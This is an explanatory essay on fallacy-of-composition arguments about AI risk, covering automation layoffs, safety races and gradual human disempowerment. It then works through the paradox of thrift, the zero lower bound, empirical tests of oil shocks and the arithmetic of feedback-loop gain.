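# When Individually Rational Choices Add Up to Catastrophe: Fallacy-of-Composition Arguments about AI Risk

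## What the fallacy of composition is, and how arguments about AI use it

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of inferring that a whole has some property because its parts have it, when nothing guarantees that the property carries over. For example, a spectator who stands up at a football match gets a better view, but only while the others stay seated. If everybody stands up, nobody sees any better than before, and everybody is now standing.

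Economists mostly use the fallacy to warn against optimistic reasoning, such as assuming that what benefits one household or firm must also benefit the country. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) use the same gap between part and whole to reach much darker conclusions. A firm, laboratory or government does what is sensible for itself, the others do likewise, and the combined result is a disaster. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter in the AI Safety Book textbook, gives the mild version of the claim, that rational and self-interested agents can together produce outcomes none of them wants. *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (AI Impacts, 2024) describes the strong version, that advanced AI will create or worsen situations that compel agents to act against their own interests, and so poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some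 equally permanent loss.

A collective-harm argument starts from choices that are rational for each actor and concludes that together they lead to catastrophe for all of them. There is nothing wrong with the form itself, since the stadium example shows that sensible choices can cancel each other out. Whether a particular argument holds depends on the steps between the individual choices and the catastrophe, and those steps are often missing.

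### From Aristotle to the economics textbooks

The name "fallacy of composition" is older than the modern idea. Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* lists "combination" among six ways in which language can make a bad argument look like a good one. His example is the sentence "A man can walk while sitting". It is true if the words are read separately, because a seated man has the ability to walk, but read together they mean that he can walk and sit at the same time. This is a fault of phrasing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* points out that it differs significantly from the modern fallacy. Aristotle comes closer to the modern fallacy in a passage of the *Rhetoric*, reproduced in *Composition and Division*, a reference page from the French research laboratory ICAR, where he rejects the line of argument that "one good thing cannot be made up of two bad things".

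By 1826 the English logician Richard Whately had described the modern version of the fallacy, in which someone establishes something about each member of a class separately and then infers that it is true of the whole class. Whately thought no fallacy was more common. In *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms* (2013), the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro retells one of Whately's examples, in which a spendthrift finds that he can afford each expense on its own and forgets that all of them together will ruin him.

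Economists then began using the concept. The 1955 edition of Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* opens with a list of true statements that sound paradoxical. For example, if all farmers work hard and nature cooperates, total farm income may fall, because a bumper crop drives down the price. If individuals try to save more in a depression, the community may end up saving less (the paradox of thrift). Samuelson took his definition of the fallacy from logic books. It is the claim that what is true of a part is "on that account alone" true of the whole.

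Those four words imply that the argument's fault is a missing step, which leaves room for repair. With a true premise about how the parts affect one another, the inference may be perfectly good. Finocchiaro goes further and denies that the fallacy is a distinct kind of bad argument. In his view, people who commit it are oversimplifying as they move from the small scale to the large. That seems right, and it means that a critic who alleges a fallacy of composition proves little until they name the interaction that the argument left out.

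### When a property does pass from parts to whole

A chair whose parts are all wooden is wooden, but a chair whose parts are all cheap may still be expensive, for instance if Gerrit Rietveld designed it. *The fallacies of composition and division revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2009) explains the difference with two distinctions from van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division*.

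An absolute property, such as being white, does not depend on a comparison. A relative property does, though the comparison is often unstated. A heavy bag is heavy for a bag, and a big mouse is not a big animal. Properties also differ in whether they depend on how the parts are arranged. Green peas make a green heap in any arrangement, but four triangles can make a larger triangle or a rectangle, depending on how they fit together. Only a property that is both absolute and independent of arrangement passes from the parts to the whole.

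| | Independent of arrangement | Dependent on arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | white, wooden: passes | triangular, edible, poisonous: does not pass |
| **Relative** | heavy, light, small: does not pass | good, strong, poor: does not pass |

Kitchen salt belongs in the top right cell because sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but salt is food. A team of world-class footballers who cannot play together belongs in the bottom right. Finocchiaro warns in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) that passing both tests is necessary for a safe transfer but may not be sufficient.

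"Heavy" and "light" are relative terms, so a whole isn't automatically heavy or light because its parts are. An agricultural machine built entirely from light aluminium parts is still not a light machine. But if every part has weight, Finocchiaro notes, the whole has weight too. If "heavy" means weighing more than ten kilograms, a machine made of heavy parts must also be heavy, because weights add up and none of them is negative. The same doesn't hold for "light", since parts that each weigh less than ten kilograms can make a machine that weighs more.

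Small steps can therefore add up to something large, and people who worry about AI are right to insist on this. But unlike weights, gains and harms have opposite signs and can cancel, and one step can change the size of the next. "Profitable" and "catastrophic" both belong in the bottom right cell of the table because they imply a comparison and depend on what everybody else is doing.

### Games in which sensible choices go wrong

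An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not take into account. A farmer who puts one more cow on the village common keeps all its milk, but the cow leaves less grass for every farmer's cows. In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, a dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each actor, in which no actor can do better by changing only their own choice.

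Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to replace their workers with AI. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism comes from *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas 2026). A firm that automates saves 3 in costs, but its former workers have less to spend. This reduces sales by 4, and the two firms share that loss equally. Each cell shows firm A's gain or loss, then firm B's, relative to neither automating.

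| | B keeps its workers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its workers** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A automates** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B keeps its workers, A earns 1 by automating and nothing by holding back. If B automates, A loses 1 by automating and 2 by holding back. Automating is therefore dominant for A, meaning that A does better by automating whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both automate and both lose 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting is dominant although all players would do better if all cooperated. Both firms automate even if they are far-sighted and know all the payoffs.

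The stag hunt looks similar but works differently. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter's share of the stag is worth 4, and a hare is worth 3.

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts a hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither choice is dominant here, because each hunter does best by making the same choice as the other. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both hunters are better off cooperating. They keep hunting hares because they don't trust each other to cooperate.

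The two games need different remedies. Once hunters have reassured each other, they have no reason to break their word. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma still gain by breaking theirs, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas dismiss voluntary promises among them as cheap talk. The payoffs have to change, for example through a tax or a contract that a court will enforce. Anyone who describes AI developers as trapped in a race should say which of the two games they are playing.

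### Two opposite errors

In the table for the two firms, automating pays each firm whatever the other does, but both lose if both automate. The optimist's error is to conclude that automation pays all firms because it pays each one. That inference goes from one firm changing course while its rival stands still to both changing at once, so no amount of evidence about single firms can establish the conclusion.

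"Each firm's choice harms others, so the total is a catastrophe." This is the pessimist's error, and it takes only one changed number to expose it. Let automation save each firm 5 instead of 3, and leave everything else alone. A firm that automates still takes 2 from its rival. Automating is still dominant. But when both firms do it, each saves 5, loses 4 in sales and finishes 1 ahead. Every single choice harmed somebody else, and both firms are better off. (The laid-off workers may not be, which is a reason to ask whose gains and losses an argument counts.)

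Even with the original numbers, each firm loses 1, and the table doesn't specify whether that means a bad quarter or bankruptcy. The pessimist therefore can't conclude from the table alone that the outcome is a catastrophe.

Showing that private gain does not guarantee common gain removes one of the optimist's reasons for expecting a good result. The result may still be good, or only somewhat worse than it might have been, so the pessimist needs separate evidence to conclude that it will be catastrophic.

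Pessimists can also commit the textbook form of the fallacy. The sociologist Robert Michels argued that all political parties, even those with democratic aims, inevitably fall under the rule of a few, and that a democratic society must therefore do the same. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* recounts the political scientist Robert Dahl's objection that parties in a democratic society compete with one another, whereas there is no such competition within a party. Michels may have been right about every party and still wrong about the society, because competition among the parties held in check the few who ruled each one.

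### Three arguments about AI

Three arguments about collective harm from AI have been discussed in detail, and they concern different actors and dangers. This section gives only the premises of each, in its proponents' terms.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give the argument about layoffs in the form of an economic model with many competing firms:

1. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving in wages.
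2. Unless the worker finds comparable income, the worker spends less, and the lost sales fall on all firms, so the firm that made the cut bears only a fraction of them.
3. Automating further than is good for all is therefore each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, even if every firm foresees the result.
4. When all firms act on this, demand falls so far that owners as well as workers end up worse off than they would have been under joint restraint. At the limit, firms reach boundless productivity and zero demand.

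The argument about safety races is older. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first AI:

1. The first AI will be so powerful that finishing first is worth a great deal.
2. A team can improve its chances of finishing first by skimping on safety precautions.
3. Each team therefore takes fewer precautions than it would if it had no rivals to beat.
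4. The winning system is then more likely to cause a disaster, and additional teams or greater enmity between them can raise the danger further.

One result of *Racing to the precipice* surprised its authors: information about the other teams also increases the risk.

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, each of them sensible where it happens. It needs no sudden takeover and no plot among machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case in six claims, which condense to four:

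1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
2. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, and those who refuse to use it will lose their place to those who do not refuse.
3. As the systems come to need people less, people lose their hold on them, and a loss in one system spreads to the rest, as when economic power buys political influence.
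4. In the end humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive, and they cannot reverse the change.

### Four questions

The three arguments have the same structure, and the same four questions can test each of them. The questions don't come from a single author, but each addresses a worry that critics or proponents have raised.

A collective-harm argument requires a harmful spillover, meaning that each act harms others. But a spillover can also be a benefit. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, which kind occurs depends on what happens to laid-off workers. If they find jobs that pay better than their old ones, each firm's automation raises its rivals' sales, and competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that AI layoffs will turn out so well, because workers displaced in the past suffered large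 and lasting losses of earnings. Still, whether the spillover is harmful has to be investigated, and cannot be inferred just from the fact that firms compete.

The next question is about gain, meaning whether the responses of others enlarge the harm. If they do not, the total is the sum of the separate harms. That sum may be serious, but stories of collapse usually rely on a loop in which layoffs cut sales and falling sales bring further layoffs. The loop grows only if each round is larger than the last, and it dies out if each round is smaller, so an argument that merely points to a loop is incomplete. In the basic version of the layoffs model, firms choose only once, all at the same time, so the model shows a loss from over-automation, but a downward spiral would need further premises.

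A growing loop may also meet resistance that weakens it, such as a falling price, a change of policy or a physical limit, but the resistance may come too late. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that reinforces the danger, as if a society could slide towards catastrophe without anybody organising against it. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the companies replacing people with AI would use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion, which would weaken the resistance. To settle this, one has to compare the speed and strength of the resistance with those of the loop and ask whether the loop can disable it, rather than just name a source of resistance or observe that one has not worked yet.

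The last question is whether the end state is catastrophic, and compared with what. One objection AI Impacts raises to the general argument is that if AI worsens destructive competition, things get worse, but not obviously enough to threaten humanity's existence. AI might also make such competition less destructive in some cases, and nobody has shown that this benefit would be smaller than the harm.

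Whether an outcome counts as a loss can depend on what it is compared with. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare firms' earnings with what the firms could earn by restraining themselves together, so firms can lose by that measure and still earn more than they do today. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an ostensibly wealthy economy, from relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe by any standard. Relative disempowerment might leave people living no worse than they do today, but Kulveit and colleagues still count it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct the economy's resources to ends of its own choosing. A reader who compares that future with the present may well accept the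 forecast and still disagree with that judgment.

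## The paradox of thrift: when everyone's saving makes everyone poorer

The paradox of thrift is the claim that when all households try to save more at the same time, their total savings may not rise and may even fall. A household that cuts its spending while the others carry on as usual builds up its savings. But the money it stops spending was somebody else's income, so when every household cuts back, every household's income falls. The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave the argument its best-known form in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). It is the standard textbook example of the fallacy of composition, and a collective-harm argument that economists have had ninety years to put into equations, dispute and test.

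### From a beehive to Keynes

The idea was already old in 1936. Nicholas Barbon wrote in 1690 that extravagance is a vice that harms the man but not trade, and Keynes recounts that Bernard Mandeville made the idea notorious with *The Fable of the Bees* (1714). Mandeville's poem describes a prosperous hive that suddenly turns frugal. The rich sell their carriages and country houses to pay their debts, and the state brings its troops home. Land and house prices fall, the building trade collapses, and craftsmen who look for work in other trades find no openings. In his commentary, Mandeville agrees that saving is the surest way for a family to grow rich, but calls it an error to think the same method would enrich a nation. A Middlesex grand jury condemned the book as a nuisance in 1723.

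Adam Smith took the other side, writing that what is prudence in every private family "can scarce be folly in that of a great Kingdom". Smith reasoned from each family to the whole kingdom without considering how families affect one another's incomes, but most economists sided firmly with him for the next century and a half. J. A. Hobson and the businessman A. F. Mummery wrote a book that blamed depressions on excessive saving. In 1889, the board that ran London's extension lectures refused to let Hobson teach political economy because a professor had read the book and thought it about as rational as trying to prove that the earth is flat.

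Keynes attributed the error to a one-sided view of saving. An individual can safely ignore the tiny effect of their spending on their own income, but the spending of all households together has a large effect on their combined income. If everyone tries to save more by consuming less, he wrote, this "will so affect incomes that the attempt necessarily defeats itself". A small worked example shows that "necessarily" is too strong.

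### The arithmetic

Imagine an island with 4,000 households, no government and no foreign trade. Its firms sell part of their output to households for consumption and the rest to one another as investment, meaning new buildings, machines and stocks of goods. Everything the firms earn goes to the households as income. Income (Y) therefore equals consumption (C) plus investment (I), all in millions of dollars a year.

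Households spend 20 plus four fifths of their income, so C = 20 + 0.8Y. The 0.8 is the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra unit of income that a household spends. Firms invest 20. Then:

Y = 20 + 0.8Y + 20, so 0.2Y = 40 and Y = 200.

Each household earns 50,000 dollars and saves 5,000. Total saving is 20, the same as investment. The two are always equal, whatever anybody intended, because saving is the income that households do not consume, investment is the output that they do not consume, and total income equals total output.

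If households now try to save 5 more, so that C = 15 + 0.8Y, firms sell 5 less and household income falls by 5. Households then cut their spending by a further 4, which lowers income by 4 and leads to another cut of 3.2. Each round is four fifths of the last, so income falls by a total of 5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25. The ratio of the final change in income to the initial change in spending is called the multiplier. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − MPC), which here is 5.

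Income settles at 175. Each household now earns 43,750 dollars and saves 5,000, the same amount as at the start. Households now save more out of any given income, but their incomes have fallen just enough to offset the increase.

A single thrifty household would never notice the problem. Suppose only one of the 4,000 households spends 1,250 dollars less. The island's income falls by five times that amount, or 6,250 dollars, and if all households share the loss equally, each earns about 1.56 dollars less and saves 31 cents less. The thrifty household still saves 1,249.69 dollars more than before. The other 3,999 households together save 1,249.69 dollars less, so total saving is unchanged, but none of them notices a loss of 31 cents.

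The example so far assumes that firms invest 20 regardless of their sales. More realistically, a firm that sells less needs fewer machines. If investment is a tenth of income, the island's income again starts at 200, but each lost dollar of income now removes 80 cents of consumption and 10 cents of investment. The multiplier rises to 10, income falls to 150, and total saving drops from 20 to 15. This is the strong form of the paradox, in which households save less in total because they tried to save more.

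The paradox does not arise if interest rates fall when households save more and firms respond to the cheaper loans by investing 25. Spending on machines then replaces the lost consumption spending, income stays at 200, and saving rises to 25. Households consume less this year, and the island has more machines next year.

| | Income | Consumption | Investment | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 |
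| Households try to save 5 more; investment stays fixed | 175 | 155 | 20 | 20 |
| The same; investment is a tenth of income | 150 | 135 | 15 | 15 |
| The same; lower interest rates raise investment by 5 | 200 | 175 | 25 | 25 |

Households behave the same way in the last three rows of the table. Only investment differs, so the dispute about thrift has mostly been about how investment changes when people save.

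### Does saving pay for investment?

The economists whom Keynes called classical regarded the interest rate as a price. Savers supply funds, firms that want to invest demand them, and the rate settles where the two amounts are equal. If people save more, the rate falls, and firms borrow and build more. As Keynes summarised the doctrine, saving lowers the rate by just enough to raise investment by the same amount, without any help from the authorities. On this view, the island would always end up in the bottom row of the table.

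Keynes accepted that this reasoning works if income is fixed, but income changes when people spend less. Saving and investment can become equal again through a fall in the interest rate or a fall in income, and the classical economists had assumed the first. In Keynes's own theory, the interest rate depends on how much money there is and how strongly people want to hold their wealth as money, so a decision to consume less need not lower it.

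The reply is easiest to follow through Keynes's comparison of saving to a decision not to have dinner today. The cook loses business at once, but the saver hasn't ordered a dinner for next week or a pair of boots for next year, so no other business has a reason to expand. Firms also judge future sales largely by present ones, so an empty restaurant discourages them from building another. Investment may then fall along with consumption, as it does in the third row.

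Friedrich Hayek had defended saving on different grounds in *The "Paradox" of Saving* (1929), seven years before Keynes's book appeared. He was criticizing a theory by Waddill Catchings, an American banker and industrialist, and William Trufant Foster, a former college president. The two had offered $5,000 for the best criticism of their theory and received 435 essays. In their account, trouble begins when a company keeps back part of its profits to expand. During construction, the builders' wages make up for the dividends that shareholders no longer receive. Once the new plant is running, more goods reach the market, but consumers have no more money to buy them. Either goods remain unsold, or prices fall until the profits disappear and production stops.

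Hayek thought that even the best of the published essays had attacked only details. In the second part of his own essay, he argued that the basic mistake was to picture production as a single stage, so that an industry could expand only by doing more of the same. In his view, saving pays for additional stages. Some people stop baking bread and start making ovens, or the steel for ovens, and the longer process eventually produces bread more cheaply. Bakers can then survive a lower price because their costs have fallen too.

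This is a good answer to Foster and Catchings, who took for granted that savings are invested and worried about what followed. It is a much weaker answer to Keynes, who denied that savings are necessarily invested. Somebody has to order the oven, and whether anyone does depends on how cheaply they can borrow and whether the interest rate can fall far enough.

### The natural rate and the zero lower bound

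The real interest rate is the stated (or nominal) rate minus expected inflation. A loan at 3 per cent costs the borrower 1 per cent a year in real terms if prices rise by 2 per cent. The natural rate of interest is the real rate at which total spending equals what the economy can produce at full employment. When households become thriftier, the natural rate falls, because credit must be cheaper to persuade others to make up the lost spending.

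A modern central bank can therefore do deliberately what the classical economists expected the market to do by itself. It lowers its rate in line with the natural rate, investment picks up, and the paradox of thrift does not appear. But the bank can't cut its rate much below zero, a limit called the zero lower bound, because people can always hold cash, which keeps its nominal value. If people expect stable prices and the natural rate is minus 3 per cent, even a nominal rate of zero is 3 percentage points too high. Spending then falls short of what the economy can produce, and incomes fall because the interest rate can't. Keynes thought the practical floor for long-term loans might be as high as 2 or 2.5 per cent, because of the cost of bringing lenders and borrowers together and uncertainty about future rates.

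How could the natural rate fall so low? Eggertsson and Krugman (2012), in *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap*, answer with a model of two groups who share the economy's income equally. Patient people lend, and impatient people borrow up to a limit. One day lenders decide that this limit was too generous, and the borrowers have to pay down their debts quickly, so they slash their spending. Somebody else must buy the goods they no longer buy, and the lenders will do so only if the return on saving falls. In the simplest version of the model the natural rate r during the squeeze is given by:

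1 + r = (Y/2 + L₁) ÷ (β × (Y/2 + L₀))

Here Y is total income, L₀ the old debt limit and L₁ the new one, and β measures how much lenders value consumption in the next period compared with this one. As an invented example, let Y be 200, L₀ 100 and β 0.98. If the limit doesn't change, r is 2 per cent. If it drops to 98, r falls to 1 per cent, which a central bank can easily deliver. If it drops to 90, r is about minus 3 per cent, which a central bank can't deliver while prices are stable. In the fuller version of the model, which includes production, a small cut in the limit does not reduce output because the interest rate offsets it, but a large cut pushes output below what the economy could produce.

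The multiplier also reappears. Borrowers who have hit their limit spend every additional dollar they earn, so when their income falls, they cut their spending further. As Eggertsson and Krugman admit, the model cannot, strictly speaking, reproduce the paradox of thrift, because it has no investment and hence no total saving that could fall. But it adds a plausible account of how an economy gets stuck at the zero lower bound, where the paradox applies.

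Eggertsson and Krugman also use the model to argue that government borrowing can help in a slump caused by too much debt. The popular objection that more debt can't cure a debt problem treats the economy as one large household. But one person's debt is another person's asset, and debt causes a slump only because debtors must cut back while their creditors have no reason to spend more. A government that can still borrow can keep spending up while indebted households recover. On the island, suppose a newly founded government borrows 5 and spends it, while firms go on investing 20. Income stays at 200, and households save the 25 they were aiming for, 20 in new machines and 5 in government bonds.

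Another way out is higher expected inflation, since a nominal interest rate of zero with expected inflation of 3 per cent gives a real rate of minus 3 per cent. The central bank would have to convince the public that it will tolerate inflation even after the slump, which is hard to do after years of promising to keep inflation low.

### Toil, flexibility and competition

At the zero lower bound, other kinds of sensible behaviour can backfire too. Eggertsson (2010), in *The Paradox of Toil*, asks what would happen if everybody woke up one morning wanting to work more. In ordinary times total employment rises. If the interest rate is stuck at zero and demand is already weak, it can fall, through the following steps:

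1. More people look for work, which pushes wages down.
2. Firms with lower wage costs cut their prices, and people expect further cuts.
3. Expected deflation raises the real interest rate. With the nominal rate at zero, expecting prices to fall by 1 per cent means a real rate of plus 1 per cent.
4. The central bank can't lower its rate to compensate, so people put off spending.
5. Firms sell less and need fewer workers than before.

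Each applicant who is willing to work for less improves their own chances of getting a job, but it doesn't follow that there will be more jobs. Eggertsson calls the paradoxes of thrift and toil two cases of the fallacy of composition, and points out that both apply in the short run. In most models, a population that wants to save and work more will produce more over longer periods.

Economists have often recommended flexible wages and prices as a remedy for unemployment. The theory is that idle workers accept lower wages, prices come down and sales recover. In Eggertsson and Krugman's model, a severe debt squeeze reverses this effect, a result known as the paradox of flexibility. Lower prices raise the real value of what borrowers owe, so borrowers cut back further, while savers have no reason to spend more with the interest rate already at zero. The more readily wages and prices fall, the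 deeper the slump. (Falling prices did make debts heavier in the 1930s, as a later section recounts.) Price changes that normally limit a downturn can therefore worsen it, so the reply that prices will adjust doesn't by itself defeat a collective-harm argument.

The German economist Wolfgang Stützel described a more general pattern, the paradox of competition, in which a step that gives one competitor an advantage stops working when all the others take it too. If total demand for detergent is steady, one manufacturer can win customers by advertising, but when all of them advertise, each sells the same amount as before and has to pay for the advertisements. Shops whose customers have a fixed amount to spend face the same problem when they all extend their opening hours.

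These examples involve no interest rate or multiplier. The detergent makers lose only what they spend on advertising, and they lose it because they cannot all gain an advantage over one another. Everyone's savings, however, can grow together. The paradox of competition is therefore harder to escape than the paradox of thrift, but usually less dangerous.

Stützel applied the same reasoning to whole countries. Any one country can improve its trade balance by importing less, but the world's exports always equal its imports, so if all countries cut their imports they only end up trading less. This limits one common way out of the paradox of thrift. A country whose people save more can keep its factories busy by selling abroad, but all countries can't do this at once because the world as a whole has no one else to sell to.

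### What happened when interest rates reached zero

For most of the twentieth century these worries were largely theoretical, but Japan's interest rates came close to zero in 1995 and America's did at the end of 2008. Households had borrowed heavily before the 2008 crisis. According to figures reproduced by Eggertsson and Krugman, household debt rose between 2000 and 2008 from 96 to 128 per cent of personal income in the United States, from 105 to 160 per cent in Britain, and from 69 to 130 per cent in Spain. Households then tried to pay down this debt. In a speech in April 2009 Janet Yellen, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, described consumers rebuilding their savings and firms cancelling investments and laying off workers to preserve cash. She said these precautions were smart for each of them but made the distress of the whole economy worse.

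The best-known evidence comes from the economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, who compared American counties. Eggertsson and Krugman report that, in this work, differences in household debt explain much of why some regions had higher unemployment than others. This supports the first half of the argument, that indebted households cut back and people around them lose their jobs as a result. It can't establish the size of the national loss, and adding up local losses to get a national total would be another inference from parts to whole. All American counties share one central bank and one federal government. Whatever those did to soften or worsen the slump affected indebted and debt-free counties alike, so comparing counties doesn't capture it.

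The paradox of thrift is hard to test on a whole economy, since nobody can order a country to save more. Economists have instead tested the reverse of the paradox of toil, which the standard modern model predicts at the zero lower bound. If greater willingness to work can shrink the economy by lowering expected inflation, an event that makes production more expensive should expand it. Higher costs lead people to expect inflation, and because the central bank leaves its rate at zero, the real rate falls and people spend sooner. In one widely used version of the model, destroying 1 per cent of a country's capital while interest rates stay constant raises output by almost 2 per cent.

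Wieland (2017), in *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?*, looked for such a boom after the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011. Forecasters raised their inflation forecasts for that year by 0.3 percentage points, and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 1.30 to 1.22 per cent, so real rates fell, as the theory requires. But industrial production dropped by 6.4 per cent from February to March, and first-quarter output was 2.0 per cent lower than in the previous quarter. The economy shrank by 0.4 per cent in 2011, when forecasters had expected it to grow by 1.5 per cent.

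An earthquake is an awkward test because factories without electricity or parts can't meet additional demand. Wieland therefore also studied cuts in the world's oil supply, which raise costs in Japan without damaging its factories. Using monthly data, Wieland isolated the changes in world oil production that earlier production, economic activity and prices did not explain, and compared their effects in Japan when rates were near zero (October 1995 to June 2006 and January 2009 to September 2015) with their effects at other times since 1986. A typical unexpected cut raised the real oil price by a little over 1 per cent. At the zero lower bound, expected inflation then rose by up to 0.13 percentage points, but again there was no boom. Industrial production fell by 0.6 per cent within two months, and unemployment rose by 0.09 percentage points within ten. The effects in normal times looked smaller,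 but the margins of error overlap, so the true effects may be the same size.

Evidence from the United States is similar. The Libyan civil war of 2011 nearly stopped exports from a country that had produced about 2 per cent of the world's oil. Wieland found that forecasters responded by expecting more inflation and less growth in the United States, where interest rates were near zero. Garin, Lester and Sims (2016), in *Are Supply Shocks Contractionary at the ZLB?*, examined the opposite kind of shock, improvements in American productivity. These raised output more at the zero lower bound than in normal times, although the theory predicted they would raise it less.

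This evidence suggests that economies behave fairly normally at zero interest rates, but Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev (2026) found the predicted reversal in *How Oil Shocks Propagate*. They identified news about oil supply from movements in oil futures prices on days when OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, announced its production plans, and traced the effects in Japan, Britain and the United States between 1975 and 2019. In normal times, news that raised the oil price by 10 per cent lowered Japanese industrial production by over 1 per cent after a year. At the zero lower bound, it raised production by about 1 per cent. American production fell by up to 0.9 per cent in normal times and rose by nearly 0.8 per cent at the bound, and the British results were in the same direction.

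When Miyamoto and colleagues used Wieland's kind of oil shock, the difference between the two periods was no longer statistically significant, possibly because those shocks hardly move the oil price. That is a good reason to give the newer result more weight, as is the fact that the three countries reached the bound at different times. But actual inflation in Japan rose more after oil news in normal times than at the bound, so the case depends on expected inflation rather than actual inflation.

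Even if Wieland is right, the paradox of thrift can still hold. The test concerns people who bring their spending forward because they expect inflation, whereas the households on the island spend less because they earn less. An importing country that pays more for oil has less to spend at home, so someone who accepts the island's arithmetic could well expect output to fall. Wieland's results do cast doubt on the paradox of toil and on the claim that government spending is unusually powerful at zero interest rates, since both depend on that response to expected inflation in the standard model.

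If Miyamoto and colleagues are right, the same rise in the price of oil shrinks an economy whose central bank responds by raising interest rates and expands one whose central bank leaves them alone. The effect of thrift also depends on interest rates. When a family saves another 1,250 dollars a year and the central bank's rate is 4 per cent, the bank can cut the rate, and the family's saving helps to pay for a new factory. If the rate is already zero, a cook may lose their job because of the same saving. Nobody can tell which will happen by studying the family more closely, because the outcome depends on what firms, the central bank and the government do next.

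## What decides whether a feedback loop dies out or runs away

On the island of savers, spending cuts lowered incomes, which led to more spending cuts, but the process died out because each round was only four fifths the size of the one before. A feedback loop is any chain of effects that comes back to its starting point. How far it goes depends on the loop gain (g), the size of each round divided by the size of the one before.

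### The arithmetic of gain

Suppose a shock of size 1 hits a loop whose gain stays constant. The first response has size g, the response to that has size g × g, and so on. The total effect T is:

T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying both sides by g gives gT = g + g² + g³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from the line above leaves T − gT = 1, and therefore:

T = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

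The multiplier from the paradox of thrift is this formula with the MPC as the gain. The formula works only if the rounds shrink. For a gain of 1.1 it gives −10, which is meaningless because the total grows without limit.

| Gain | First five rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
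| 1.1 | 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

All three rows describe a self-reinforcing loop, but only the last one runs away. With a gain below 1, the loop amplifies the shock and then stops. The damage can still be serious, since a gain of 0.9 makes a loss ten times as large. But anyone who predicts a collapse has to show either that the gain exceeds 1 or that the amplified loss would itself be ruinous.

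The first few rounds are a poor guide to whether a loop will die out or run away. After three rounds, the totals for gains of 0.9 and 1.1 are 2.7 and 3.3, which an observer with patchy data could easily confuse. Small errors in estimating the gain also matter most when it is close to 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the final total from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

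When one change provokes several responses, their gains add up. On the island where investment also depended on income, consumption contributed 0.8 and investment 0.1, for a total gain of 0.9. A response that acts as a brake is subtracted. If a loop has a gain of 1.1 but falling prices offset 0.3 of each round's loss, the net gain is 0.8 and the final total is 5 times the initial change.

### When one person's choice encourages another's

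In social loops, much of the gain comes from how people respond to one another. Actions are strategic complements if one person doing more of them makes them more attractive to others, and strategic substitutes if it makes them less attractive. Hunting stags is a complement because it succeeds only if the other hunter does it too. Grazing cows on a common is a substitute because each cow a neighbour adds leaves less grass for the next.

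Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguish spillovers, which change what other people earn, from complementarities, which change what they choose to do. In the payoff table for the two firms, automating was worth exactly 1 more than holding back, whatever the rival did. Each firm's automation hurt the other but gave it no additional reason to automate, so there was a harmful spillover but no feedback loop.

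To measure complementarity, Cooper and John ask how much one player would raise its output if all the others raised theirs by one unit. This amount is the slope of the player's reaction curve. It acts as the loop gain, so the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − slope). One of their examples is an economy with two sectors, where producers in each spend half their income on the other's goods. Suppose outsiders spend 30 more in the first sector (the figures are invented). Its producers then spend 15 more in the second, whose producers spend 7.5 more in the first, and so on until total sales have risen by 60, so the slope is a half and the multiplier is 2. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races apply a similar test to countries that react to each other's weapons.

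The same economy can contain substitutes. If several firms make the same product and one expands, the price falls and the others have a reason to produce less. So evidence that competitors react to one another doesn't establish that they amplify a shock.

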